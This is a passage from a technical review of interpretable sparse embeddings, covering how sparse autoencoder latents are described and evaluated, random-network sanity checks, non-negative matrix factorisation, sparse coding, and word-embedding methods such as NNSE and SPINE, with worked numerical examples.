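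The formula also gives higher scores to sentences that share wording. Trifonov and colleagues report that groups of sentences with a long common opening score around −2 or higher, so a dimension for captions that begin the same way can score higher than one for a real subject. Paulo and Belrose tried a related shortcut, using a small embedding model to measure whether the passages that activate a latent resemble one another. Its scores correlated only moderately with human intrusion scores (0.48, compared with 0.84 when a large language model did the intrusion test).

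### Descriptions written and scored by language models

An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have language models describe them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) divides the process into three stages. In the first, a model writes a description of a latent from passages that activate it. The second tests how well the description predicts the latent's activations, and the third combines the scores for individual latents into one score for the whole SAE.

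The second step has several versions. In simulation, which OpenAI introduced, a model reads the description and estimates the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation with the real activations. EleutherAI's Delphi system cut the cost about 150-fold by asking a model simpler questions. In detection, the model judges whether a passage activates the latent, and in fuzzing it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead has a model write new texts from the description, five that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the researchers run them through the network to compare the activations.

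These scores are fairly repeatable, though they could still measure the wrong thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reran a set of standard evaluations five times on one SAE and found that a difference of 0.04 between two SAEs' description scores would be much larger than the variation between runs.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that simple rules could get high scores without using the descriptions. In fuzzing runs stored on the website Neuronpedia, passages that did not activate the latent had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and those that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the inactive passages, averaged 96.9% accuracy across active and inactive passages, compared with 83.8% for language models given the descriptions. Another rule was not given that number and instead compared mark counts within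 a run. It reached 90.2% on 500 further latents, compared with 84.4% for the language models, but had no clear advantage on a small set from a newer model.

A fuzzing score of 84% is therefore weak evidence that a description is good, but this doesn't mean that the descriptions are empty or that language models get their scores by counting. When Chen removed the cues from the marks, the score of the one model tested hardly changed. In a separate simulation test on passages cut at random points, predictions correlated 0.331 with the real activations when the scorer had the right description and 0.013 when it had another latent's. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of SAEs are wrong. Paulo and Belrose's intrusion test may need the same check, because random marks could reveal the intruder regardless of the passage's content.

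### How many active dimensions a person can take in

A vector with 8,454 dimensions still has more than 400 active ones when 95% of its values are zero. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023), in *Sparser is better*, argue that a readable vector should have about ten. They took this number from older psychological experiments on how many properties people list when they describe a thing and how many items they can hold in memory, and did not test it on readers.

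They did test how much performance drops when vectors are cut down to that size. They compared word2vec with two sparse methods, SPINE and SINr. SINr links words that occur together, finds densely connected groups in the resulting network, and gives each group a dimension. For every word, they kept only the k largest coordinates, with k between 10 and 250, and checked how well the cosine similarities between words still agreed with people's ratings.

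When the vectors were cut to about 50 active dimensions, all three methods performed much as before, and SINr improved, perhaps because the small coordinates were mostly noise. With ten, all three did worse, word2vec most of all. Replacing the remaining values with 1s ruined word2vec's performance but did much less damage to the sparse methods, at least when they were trained on the larger of two text collections. A reader can take in ten dimensions at once but not 50, so making the vectors short enough to read loses some of the meaning.

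The vectors themselves show why a short list is not enough. Even after a cut to 100 dimensions, the strongest dimension in word2vec was the same for "insulin", "mint" and "oxygen", with "scalar", "tablespoon", "vesicular" and "dystrophy" as its top words. It has no obvious theme and does not distinguish the three words. SINr's three strongest dimensions for "mint" had these top words:

- "tbsp", "oregano", "diced", "dijon"
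- "Gibson", "gigged", "charvel", "Ibanez"
- "minted", "minting", "hoards", "coinages"

In a vector for "mint", a reader can recognise the herb and the coins. The guitar brands also make a readable dimension, but it takes some thought to guess that they may be there because sellers describe instruments as "in mint condition". Similarity ratings can't measure this difficulty, so testing for it requires people to read whole vectors, as in Kubaty and colleagues' small studies of concept lists for pictures.

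### Comparing latents with human annotations

Klotz and colleagues start from concepts that people have already labelled in pictures, so they don't need written descriptions. They used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as the colour of the upper parts or the pattern on the breast, and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained four types of SAE, with 128 to 4,096 latents, on embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained on images alone.

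For each attribute, the researchers first find the latent whose activations best match the annotations. The match score, F1, combines precision (the share of pictures activating the latent that have the attribute) with recall (the share of pictures with the attribute that activate the latent). A precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.5 give 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. Since an SAE may split "striped belly" into "striped" and "belly", they also match small groups of latents. They pick the best latent, set aside the pictures it accounts for, and look for another that covers the rest.

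A good match may still be a coincidence, as in the "sports ball" example, so the second step is to edit the pictures. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After checks, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained. If the latents for "spotted" switch on in 60% of pairs and those for "plain" switch off in 50%, with no changes in the wrong direction, the edit score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.

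Trained SAEs matched the attributes better than untrained ones, but only partially. When groups could contain up to ten latents, for example, one type of SAE trained on the everyday scenes had an F1 about 0.34 above that of an untrained SAE with 256 latents and 0.40 above it with 2,048. Every SAE stayed well below simple classifiers trained on the full embeddings, so the embeddings hold information about the attributes that the latents don't isolate. As latents were added to one common type trained on CLIP's bird embeddings, the match score rose until there were 2,048, but the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the extra matches were probably coincidences, and Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

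Latents matched to attributes outside the edit should have stayed the same, but they switched on or off in about 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The researchers consider this rate low, and some of the changes may come from flaws in the edited pictures. Still, an error in one of five cases, as with birds, could easily mislead someone comparing two individual photographs.

The test is also limited by its annotations. A latent for orange plumage scored poorly on "orange upper parts" because many of the birds that activated it were orange underneath, and the test gives no credit to a readable latent for a feature that nobody annotated. The edits also show only what activates a latent, not whether a system that uses the embedding relies on that latent.

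### Comparisons with random networks

A readability score can't show that an SAE has found what a trained network learned if a network that has learned nothing gets a similar score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues gave language models random weights and trained SAEs on them (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Klotz and colleagues used an untrained SAE.

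| Study | Random part | Trained part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | Language model | SAE | On the largest model, fuzzing scores overlap with those for the trained model |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Each latent's output direction, which can move only slightly in training | Language model and the rest of the SAE | Description score 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE |
| Korznikov and colleagues | The weights that determine what activates each latent | Language model and the rest of the SAE | About 30% of latents have description scores above 0.7 |
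| Klotz and colleagues | SAE | Image model | Edit score near zero |

An SAE can find easily described latents in a random language model because even a random network gives each word its own fixed vector, which the SAE can pick out. Many latents in the random models responded to just one word, such as "papers" or "trainers". When Heap and colleagues gave a word a new random vector each time it occurred, the scores fell almost to chance.

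Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, as would be expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but mostly stayed low in the random models. The two kinds of network therefore yield different latents, but the usual score does not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues say their result does not mean that SAEs fail on trained models. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in their smallest models, and they cite earlier work in which description scores did separate trained from random one-layer models, and SAEs found much more structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. A reply in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports other researchers' view that the findings are valid but partly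 due to how the descriptions were produced. It adds that SAEs may learn features of the data rather than of the model.

The near-tie between 0.88 and 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because training could still change the supposedly random latents in that test. Korznikov and colleagues required each output direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so there was plenty of room to learn. Training could also change the weights that determine what activates a latent, and the descriptions depend on those activations. When the researchers froze these weights instead, only 30% of latents were readable, which is far fewer but still a lot for untrained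 patterns.

Two other measures gave similar results. The single best latent for a concept such as sentiment identified it with 69% accuracy in the partly random SAEs and 72% in normal ones. With 73,728 latents, some will fit almost any concept by chance, which is why Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE. On a test of editing facts through the latents, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and normal ones 0.72. But across all the models Korznikov and colleagues tested, normal SAEs were significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on these two measures. They describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

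How much testing a latent needs depends on what the embedding is for. A latent that reliably detects the word "papers" is useful for sorting documents even if it comes from a random network. A claim about what a trained model has learned needs a comparison with a randomised version of the model, and a claim about what the model uses also needs an experiment that changes the latent.

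## Non-negative factorisation and sparse coding

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse coding are older methods that determine the axes training usually leaves arbitrary. Each adds a requirement that most rotations would break. NMF forbids negative numbers, and sparse coding penalises non-zero coordinates.

### Factors that can only add

NMF starts with a table X of non-negative numbers, one row per item, and looks for two smaller non-negative tables whose product comes close to it:

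X ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H

If X has n rows and m columns, W is n × r and H is r × m, where the user chooses the rank r. Each row of W is an item's new embedding, with r dimensions. Each row of H is a factor, which describes one of those dimensions in terms of the original columns. The rows of H form the dictionary, the set of directions whose weighted sums rebuild the original vectors.

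Suppose we count the words "cat", "fur", "car" and "wheel" in three documents and get (2, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 3, 3). The table below compares NMF at r = 2 with singular value decomposition (SVD), the standard way to compress a table. The middle columns show each factor, and the last three show each document's coordinate on it.

| Factor | cat | fur | car | wheel | Doc. 1 | Doc. 2 | Doc. 3 |
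|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, first | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| NMF, second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| SVD, first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.20 | 3.84 | 5.04 |
| SVD, second | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 2.56 | −1.80 | 0.76 |

NMF and SVD both rebuild the counts exactly. NMF finds a cat factor and a car factor, and represents the third document as two parts cat and three parts car. The first SVD factor mixes all four words, and the second gives the cat words and the car words opposite signs.

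The first document doesn't mention wheels, but SVD's first factor gives it 1.20 × 0.64 = 0.77 of "wheel", which the second factor then removes. In NMF, no factor can remove what another has added, so a factor that contains "wheel" fits documents without wheels poorly. The factors that work best therefore contain things that occur together, and these are often parts of a larger whole. Lee and Seung's *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization* (1999) found factors for features such as eyes and noses in pictures of faces.

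### Computing the factors

Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2000), measure the fit by the squared error

‖X − WH‖² = Σ (Xᵢⱼ − (WH)ᵢⱼ)²

and reduce it by alternating two updates:

H ← H ∘ (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH)
W ← W ∘ (XHᵀ) / (WHHᵀ)

The circle means multiplication entry by entry, and the division is also done entry by entry. Everything on the right is non-negative, so the entries of W and H stay non-negative. When WH matches X exactly, every entry of both fractions equals 1, and W and H stop changing.

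If W already has its final values from the example and every entry of H starts at 1, one step changes the first row of H to (0.57, 0.57, 0.43, 0.43) and the second to (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75). Further steps bring the rows closer to (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). In this example the small entries shrink towards zero without reaching it, so a user who wants true zeros has to pick a cut-off.

The updates are a form of gradient descent, which moves each entry in the direction that lowers the error. Lee and Seung give every entry its own step size, chosen so that the usual subtraction becomes a multiplication. They prove that neither update can increase the error. The updates may still miss the best factorisation, because the error can have several local minima. Finding the best factorisation is NP-hard in general, so a fast method that always succeeds is unlikely to exist.

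### When the factors are unique

Without the ban on negative numbers, W and H would have the same freedom as word2vec's two sets of vectors, since any invertible matrix Q and its inverse could go between them:

WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H)

The ban on negative entries removes most of that freedom in the example. The first two rows of W are (2, 0) and (0, 3). Multiplying them by Q gives twice its first row and three times its second, so Q cannot have negative entries. Q⁻¹ cannot have them either, because H has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1). The only matrices that meet both conditions reorder or rescale the dimensions. A rotation by 45 degrees does not, since it would turn the second document's embedding from (0, 3) into (−2.12, 2.12).

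This argument relies on the document purely about cats and the one purely about cars. If the collection held only (3, 3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 3, 3), the cat and car factors would still fit, with embeddings (3, 1) and (1, 3). But the two documents could also serve as the factors, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and so could many pairs in between. Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2003), show that this ambiguity arises whenever every entry of the table is above zero, so in that case a perfect fit is not evidence that the factors are the right ones.

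They also prove that the factors are unique when a collection of pictures meets three conditions. Each picture must be a sum of parts, each of which can take several positions. Every part in every position must have a pixel that nothing else lights up, and the collection must include all combinations of positions. For text, the equivalent of such a pixel is a word that occurs with only one topic. Few real collections contain every combination, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

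Donoho and Stodden tested NMF on 256 drawings of a swimmer with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF separated all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several factors. The torso violates the conditions for a unique factorisation because it is in every drawing. Each drawing shows the left arm in exactly one position, so adding the torso to all four left-arm factors reconstructs the drawings just as well as keeping it separate. Anything that nearly all items share, such as the word "the" in English documents, can appear in other factors in the same way.

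### Adding a penalty

Non-negativity tends to produce zeros, but the user cannot choose how many. Patrik Hoyer's 2004 version of NMF makes sparsity an explicit setting. Hoyer measures the sparseness of a vector v with n entries as

sparseness(v) = (√n − Σ|vᵢ| / √Σvᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

The sparseness measure gives 1 for (1, 0, 0, 0), 0.59 for (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 for (1, 1, 1, 1). The user sets a target sparseness for W, H or both. After each gradient step, the algorithm replaces each constrained vector with the nearest non-negative vector that meets the target.

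Sparse coding, which neuroscientists have used to model vision, puts the preference for zeros into the objective instead:

minimise Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − aᵢD‖² + λ Σⱼ|aᵢⱼ| )

Here xᵢ is an item's original vector, aᵢ is its sparse embedding, D is the dictionary and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The dictionary entries need a limit on their length, because otherwise tiny coordinates paired with huge dictionary entries would make the penalty negligible.

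A one-dimensional case shows why this penalty produces exact zeros. Minimising (x − a)² + λ|a| over a with λ = 1 gives a = 1.5 when x is 2 and a = 0 when x is 0.3. The penalty moves every value toward zero by λ/2, and values smaller than λ/2 become exactly zero. A squared penalty, λa², would halve both values to 1 and 0.15, leaving both nonzero.

Plain NMF needs non-negative data and normally uses fewer factors than the data have columns. Sparse coding accepts negative numbers, and its dictionary can have more entries than the original vector has dimensions. It can therefore give separate dimensions to features that a network stores in superposition, which no rotation can do. Many versions of sparse coding combine the sparsity penalty with non-negative coordinates. Both methods solve a small optimisation problem for every new item, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns an encoder that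 produces the embedding directly.

A penalty does not guarantee the right features either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) studies sparse coding with non-negative coordinates. This method recovers features stably if, while any one feature is off, the others still range over their full set of values. Recovery becomes unreliable when two features have similar directions and are never both off, because merging them then raises the loss only slightly.

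### Sparse word embeddings

Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) applied these ideas to word embeddings in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. They argue that people are unlikely to store all the properties a thing lacks, such as a dog's lack of wheels. Their method, NNSE, is sparse coding with non-negative coordinates, though its dictionary may contain negative numbers.

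They counted how often each of 35,560 words occurred in web documents and in grammatical relations with other words. To save computation, they compressed the counts to 2,000 dimensions with SVD before running NNSE. The number of active dimensions per word grew much more slowly than the length of the embedding.

| NNSE dimensions | Active per word | Words per dimension | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
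| 50 | 9.0 | 6,422 | 82% |
| 300 | 28.8 | 3,419 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 51.1 | 1,818 | 95% |

(The paper prints 99.95% for the last figure, which doesn't fit its own counts.)

In the word intrusion test, people found the intruder for 92% of NNSE's dimensions and 46% of SVD's when each model had 300 dimensions. Three paid workers judged each set of six words, and the majority answer counted. At the other two sizes tested, NNSE scored at least 72% and SVD at most 44%. SVD's strongest dimension for "pear" had top words such as "action", "records" and "government". In NNSE, "pear" had a weight of 0.84 on a dimension of fruits, 0.25 on one of plural fruit names, and 0.10 on one of trees.

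Murphy and colleagues found that NNSE lost little quality if it had enough dimensions. On five tests of word similarity and categories, SVD did best with 200 to 300 dimensions, while NNSE needed at least 1,000 to reach a similar level. The two also had almost the same peak accuracy in predicting brain scans of nine people thinking about 60 everyday objects. But NNSE's intrusion score was highest at 300 dimensions, so the most readable version was not the most accurate. The 1,000-dimension version has about 51 active dimensions per word, far more than the ten or so that Guillot and colleagues consider readable.

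NNSE differs from SVD in both its penalty and its ban on negative coordinates, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, provide some evidence about the penalty alone. They applied sparse coding to four existing sets of dense word vectors, making them 10 or 20 times longer while allowing negative coordinates. More than 90% of the resulting entries were zero. In a second version, they forbade negative coordinates and replaced every non-zero value with 1, which gives binary vectors much like sparse distributed representations (SDRs).

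The scores below average one similarity test and six text classification tasks.

| Original vectors | Dense | Sparse | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 300 dimensions | 76.2 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Skip-gram, 300 dimensions | 78.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| Global context, 50 dimensions | 61.9 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| Multilingual, 48 dimensions | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 |

The sparse vectors are computed entirely from the dense ones, so they can't contain new information about the words. They must present the same information in a form that a simple classifier can use more easily. Part of the gain may come from their length, because a classifier with 3,000 inputs has many more weights to adjust than one with 300. Faruqui and colleagues did not compare them with dense vectors of the same length. The gains were largest for the shortest dense vectors. On the similarity test alone, the sparse skip-gram vectors did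 slightly worse than the dense ones.

Three judges found the intruder 71% of the time with the sparse vectors and 57% with the dense ones. Guessing among the five words would give 20%. The penalty therefore seems to help even when coordinates can be negative. The improvement is smaller than NNSE's, but the two studies used different vectors and versions of the test. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each set, which may be easier to read than the rest. A 3,000-dimension GloVe vector with 91% zeros also still has about 270 non-zero values, too many to read in full.

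Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, applied the same method to medical text. They report far more readable dimensions and no loss of performance in downstream tasks. Because medical experts for an intrusion test were hard to find, the researchers checked the top words of each dimension against 93 categories from a medical dictionary.

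The dimensions don't need to be named if the dictionary consists of words. *Word Equations* (Templeton, 2021) uses the embeddings of ordinary words as the dictionary, together with some directions for grammar. The embedding of "carbon" is 0.79 "nitrogen" plus 0.30 "fossil", 0.13 "wood" and smaller amounts of other words. Templeton allowed negative coordinates, and some are hard to interpret, such as the −0.025 "demon" in "reefs", which also includes 0.68 "islands".

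### Non-negative coordinates from the start

All of these methods rework counts or finished embeddings. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead build the non-negativity constraint into training in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it differently, and trains a network to give the copies similar embeddings and to keep the embeddings of different pictures apart. Wang and colleagues end the network with a ReLU, so no coordinate can be negative.

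Two non-negative vectors have a dot product of zero only if they share no active dimension. Training pushes the dot products of unrelated pictures towards zero, so these pictures have to use different dimensions. In an ordinary dense embedding, positive and negative products can cancel, so two unrelated pictures can both be active in every dimension.

For one form of the training objective, the method is provably equivalent to NMF. It factorises a table of how often two altered pictures come from the same original, and W and H hold the same embeddings. If every hidden category has at least one picture that belongs to it alone, the solution is unique apart from the order and scale of the dimensions. Each dimension then measures how likely a picture is to belong to one category. The proof assumes that the two altered pictures are drawn independently from a category, which is a strong idealisation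 when both are crops of one photograph.

About 90% of the coordinates were zero for any one picture, without reducing accuracy. The next table compares ordinary and non-negative training on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Classification is the percentage accuracy of a linear classifier, and retrieval is how well the ten nearest pictures match the query's category, scored out of 100.

| Dimensions kept | Classification, ordinary | Classification, non-negative | Retrieval, ordinary | Retrieval, non-negative |
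|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| The 512 most active | 66.5 | 68.9 | 10.2 | 14.2 |
| A random 512 | 66.2 | 64.3 | 10.0 | 8.2 |

The non-negative network concentrates its useful information in a minority of dimensions, so one can drop three quarters of the dimensions without loss by choosing the right ones. However, it also wastes capacity, and in one run 86 of the 512 dimensions were not active for any image. A change to the training signal reduced this problem on smaller datasets but did worse than plain ReLU on the ImageNet subset.

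The evidence for readability is less complete. Wang and colleagues found that the pictures that activate a dimension belonged to the same labelled class more consistently than with ordinary training. However, a dimension for "striped" would score badly on this measure because many classes have stripes, and no one was given an intrusion test. On a separate measure of how distinct each dimension is from the others, the score for the top ten dimensions improved from 0.79 to 5.93, but the average over all dimensions hardly changed (0.47 to 0.48).

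Features that many pictures share cause problems here, as the swimmer's torso did. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) traces a conflict in the training objective to these shared features, which make unrelated pictures look similar. It adds gates that can switch the features off during the comparison, and reports a 142% gain in the consistency of the dimensions with no loss of accuracy.

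### Data with negative values

Most existing embeddings contain negative numbers, so plain NMF cannot factorise them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that shifting or clipping the values to remove the negatives may distort the structure of the space. Semi-NMF can factorise the original values because it requires only the coordinates to be non-negative and lets the dictionary take either sign. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) combines semi-NMF with a sparsity penalty to find concepts inside models that handle both pictures and text.

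The relaxation restores much of the freedom that NMF removed. Donoho and Stodden note that non-negative coordinates alone leave infinitely many solutions. In the example with three documents, the factors (1, 1, −0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 1, 1) also fit exactly, and the first document gets the non-negative embedding (2.67, 1.33). The first dimension now means "cats minus half as many cars". Semi-NMF therefore needs a further preference, such as sparsity, to produce readable factors.

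*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) factorises the neuron activations of language models, so each factor is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. To make this dictionary of factors sparse, each step of the factorisation ends by keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in each factor, about 143 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The coordinates show which words in the training text produced a factor, and a language model uses those words to describe it.

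More than three quarters of the factors responded more strongly to new sentences that fitted their description than to neutral ones. Published SAEs did about as well. Shafran and colleagues also amplified each factor while the model continued the phrase "I think that", and had another model judge whether the text expressed the concept and remained fluent. On this test semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer examined, and it often matched or beat a method that learns each direction from labelled sentences.

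The seven factors for the days of the week share a core set of neurons. Amplifying this core in GPT-2 Large raised the model's scores for all seven days, while amplifying only the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score and lowered most of the others. The grouping therefore reflects how the model uses these neurons.

These results come from small experiments. The main training text was 200 generated sentences about 20 concepts, and the researchers tried at most 400 factors in their main comparisons, while published SAEs have tens of thousands of latents. Semi-NMF also did better than SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same text, but the researchers found it hard to train SAEs well on so little data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that systematic comparisons at large scale remain limited.

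### Choosing the rank and the starting point

The user has to choose the number of factors, and the fit alone is a poor guide. With one factor, the three documents collapse into a single mixture of cats and cars. With three, NMF can fit the counts exactly by giving each document, including (2, 2, 3, 3), its own factor, so the factors need not separate cats from cars. Murphy and colleagues suggest that with 50 dimensions, NNSE had to use each dimension for several concepts. Longer embeddings do not always help. The sparse GloVe vectors worked best at ten times their original length, and in one layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, Shafran and colleagues found that more factors made the descriptions fit worse.

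The starting values matter because the updates can settle in different local minima. Shafran and colleagues compared random starting values with values based on SVD and values based on clustering. The average scores were similar, but clustering needed about 1,500 steps to settle, compared with 3,300 for a random start. Similar averages don't mean that the runs found the same factors, so anyone who wants to give the dimensions permanent names should run the method several times and keep the factors that recur.

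## Sparse autoencoders

Unlike sparse coding, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no separate search for each item, so it can handle the enormous numbers of vectors that language models and satellites produce.

### One vector through a toy autoencoder

The encoder turns a dense vector h into a longer, sparse vector z, and the decoder rebuilds h from z:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

Each entry of z is a latent. The columns of D form the dictionary, with one direction of length 1 for each latent. Training adjusts the matrices U and D and the offsets b and c to lower the average of

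‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding h, and the second is the same penalty on non-zero values as in sparse coding.

Suppose a cat photograph has the two-dimensional embedding h = (1.0, 0.2), and the SAE has three latents. U has the same directions as D, every entry of b is −0.3, c is zero and λ is 0.6.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with h | After the offset | After ReLU |
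|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| vehicle | (0, 1) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| invoice | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.76 | −1.06 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results, which gives 0.7 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0). The squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 and the penalty is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the loss is 0.55. With b at zero, the SAE would rebuild the photograph exactly from 1.0 "animal" and 0.2 "vehicle", but the penalty alone would be 0.72. Training therefore favours using "animal" alone, even though the result is less accurate.

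A search can find better coordinates than this simple encoder, but Shi and colleagues report an argument for using the simple encoder anyway. A network can only apply simple operations to its own vectors, so it may be unable to use a feature that takes a long search to find. The researchers who proposed this argument did not test it.

### Ways to enforce sparsity

In the toy example, the penalty shrinks "animal" from 1.0 to 0.7 even though that latent should be active. Gated SAEs avoid this by computing separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and penalising only the first part. At many of the places in a network where researchers compared them with standard SAEs, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for the same reconstruction accuracy. But human judges who didn't know which SAE a latent came from found both kinds about equally readable.

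TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each item. With k = 1 and no offset, the toy SAE returns (1.0, 0), and the error falls to 0.04. TopK also lets the user set the number of active latents directly, instead of searching for the right λ by trial and error.

TopK gives a photograph of a clear sky as many latents as a photograph of a busy street. BatchTopK lets the number vary by choosing the largest values across a whole batch. With 1,000 items and k = 32, it keeps the 32,000 largest values, so complex items can have more than 32 latents and simple ones fewer. After training, it keeps the values above a fixed cut-off instead of comparing items with each other.

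All of these rules can cause absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "fish", (0, 1) stands for whatever distinguishes trout from other fish, and a picture of a trout is (1, 1). Two separate latents rebuild the picture with values that add up to 2. A single "trout" latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds it just as well with a value of 1.41. Both an L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active latents favour the single latent. The "fish" latent then stays at zero for trout, so anyone who uses it to count pictures of fish will miss the trout.

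Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, are designed to reduce absorption. They use BatchTopK, but the first latents, perhaps 200 out of 1,000, must also rebuild the vector without the others. A "trout" latent further down the list cannot contribute to that reconstruction, so an early "fish" latent has to stay active for trout. In a test on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using latents that detect a word's first letter, the absorption score fell from 0.49 to 0.05 at equal sparsity, while the share of variance explained fell by two percentage points. However, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other types on models trained on board games, where the researchers knew the true features.

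### Dead latents and names

A latent that is never active, called a dead latent, gets no signal from the reconstruction error, so training on that error cannot repair it. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents in very wide SAEs can be dead. One remedy is to initialize the encoder with the dictionary's directions and train the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations. Dead latents are still a problem, since only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive.

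The surviving latents are numbered but unlabeled. For text, a language model usually writes the labels. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, show the model ten random phrases that activate a latent and ten that don't, and it writes a label such as "mentions of dogs". The latent keeps that label for every document run through the SAE.

### SPINE, an early autoencoder for words

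Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to make word embeddings readable in *SPINE* (2017), before researchers used SAEs to study language models. They turned 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors for 15,000 common words into sparse vectors with 1,000 dimensions. A capped ReLU kept every coordinate between 0 and 1. Adding random noise to the input during training made the embeddings 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

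SPINE's loss has three parts:

- The reconstruction loss is the squared error in rebuilding the original vector.
- The average sparsity loss penalises a dimension if its average value over all words exceeds a target, which they set to 0.15.
- The partial sparsity loss adds z(1 − z) for each coordinate z, which is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5.

The third part, the partial sparsity loss, penalizes values between 0 and 1. If a dimension has the value 0.5 for each of four words, its average is 0.5, the same as if it were 1 for two of them and 0 for the others. The second part, the average sparsity loss, depends only on this average, so it is the same in both cases. The partial sparsity loss is 0.25 per word in the first case and zero in the second. Adding it made the embeddings 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec at a similar reconstruction error.

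Subramanian and colleagues paid crowd workers to do the word intrusion test on 300 dimensions of each embedding. Each question had five words, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Original vectors | Dense | Sparse coding (Faruqui and colleagues' method) | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The dense vectors did little better than guessing. Sparse coding scored far lower here than the 71% that Faruqui and colleagues had reported for their own method, perhaps because they tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance, while this study picked dimensions at random. The comparison also somewhat favours SPINE, because its designers chose its settings with an automatic measure of topic coherence, while the recommended settings for sparse coding came from a word similarity task.

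SPINE made the vectors more readable with little loss of accuracy. It beat the original GloVe vectors on six of seven language tasks and the original word2vec vectors on three, but did worse than both on word similarity. However, a target of 0.15 across 1,000 dimensions allows about 150 fully active dimensions per word, so the vectors as a whole were still too long to read.

### Comparing collections of text

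Jiang and colleagues apply SAEs to a newer problem, finding patterns in large collections of documents. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each document, and an SAE converts the model's activations into values for 65,536 latents. They keep each latent's highest value in the document. This produces one sparse embedding per document, and it works even if another model wrote the text.

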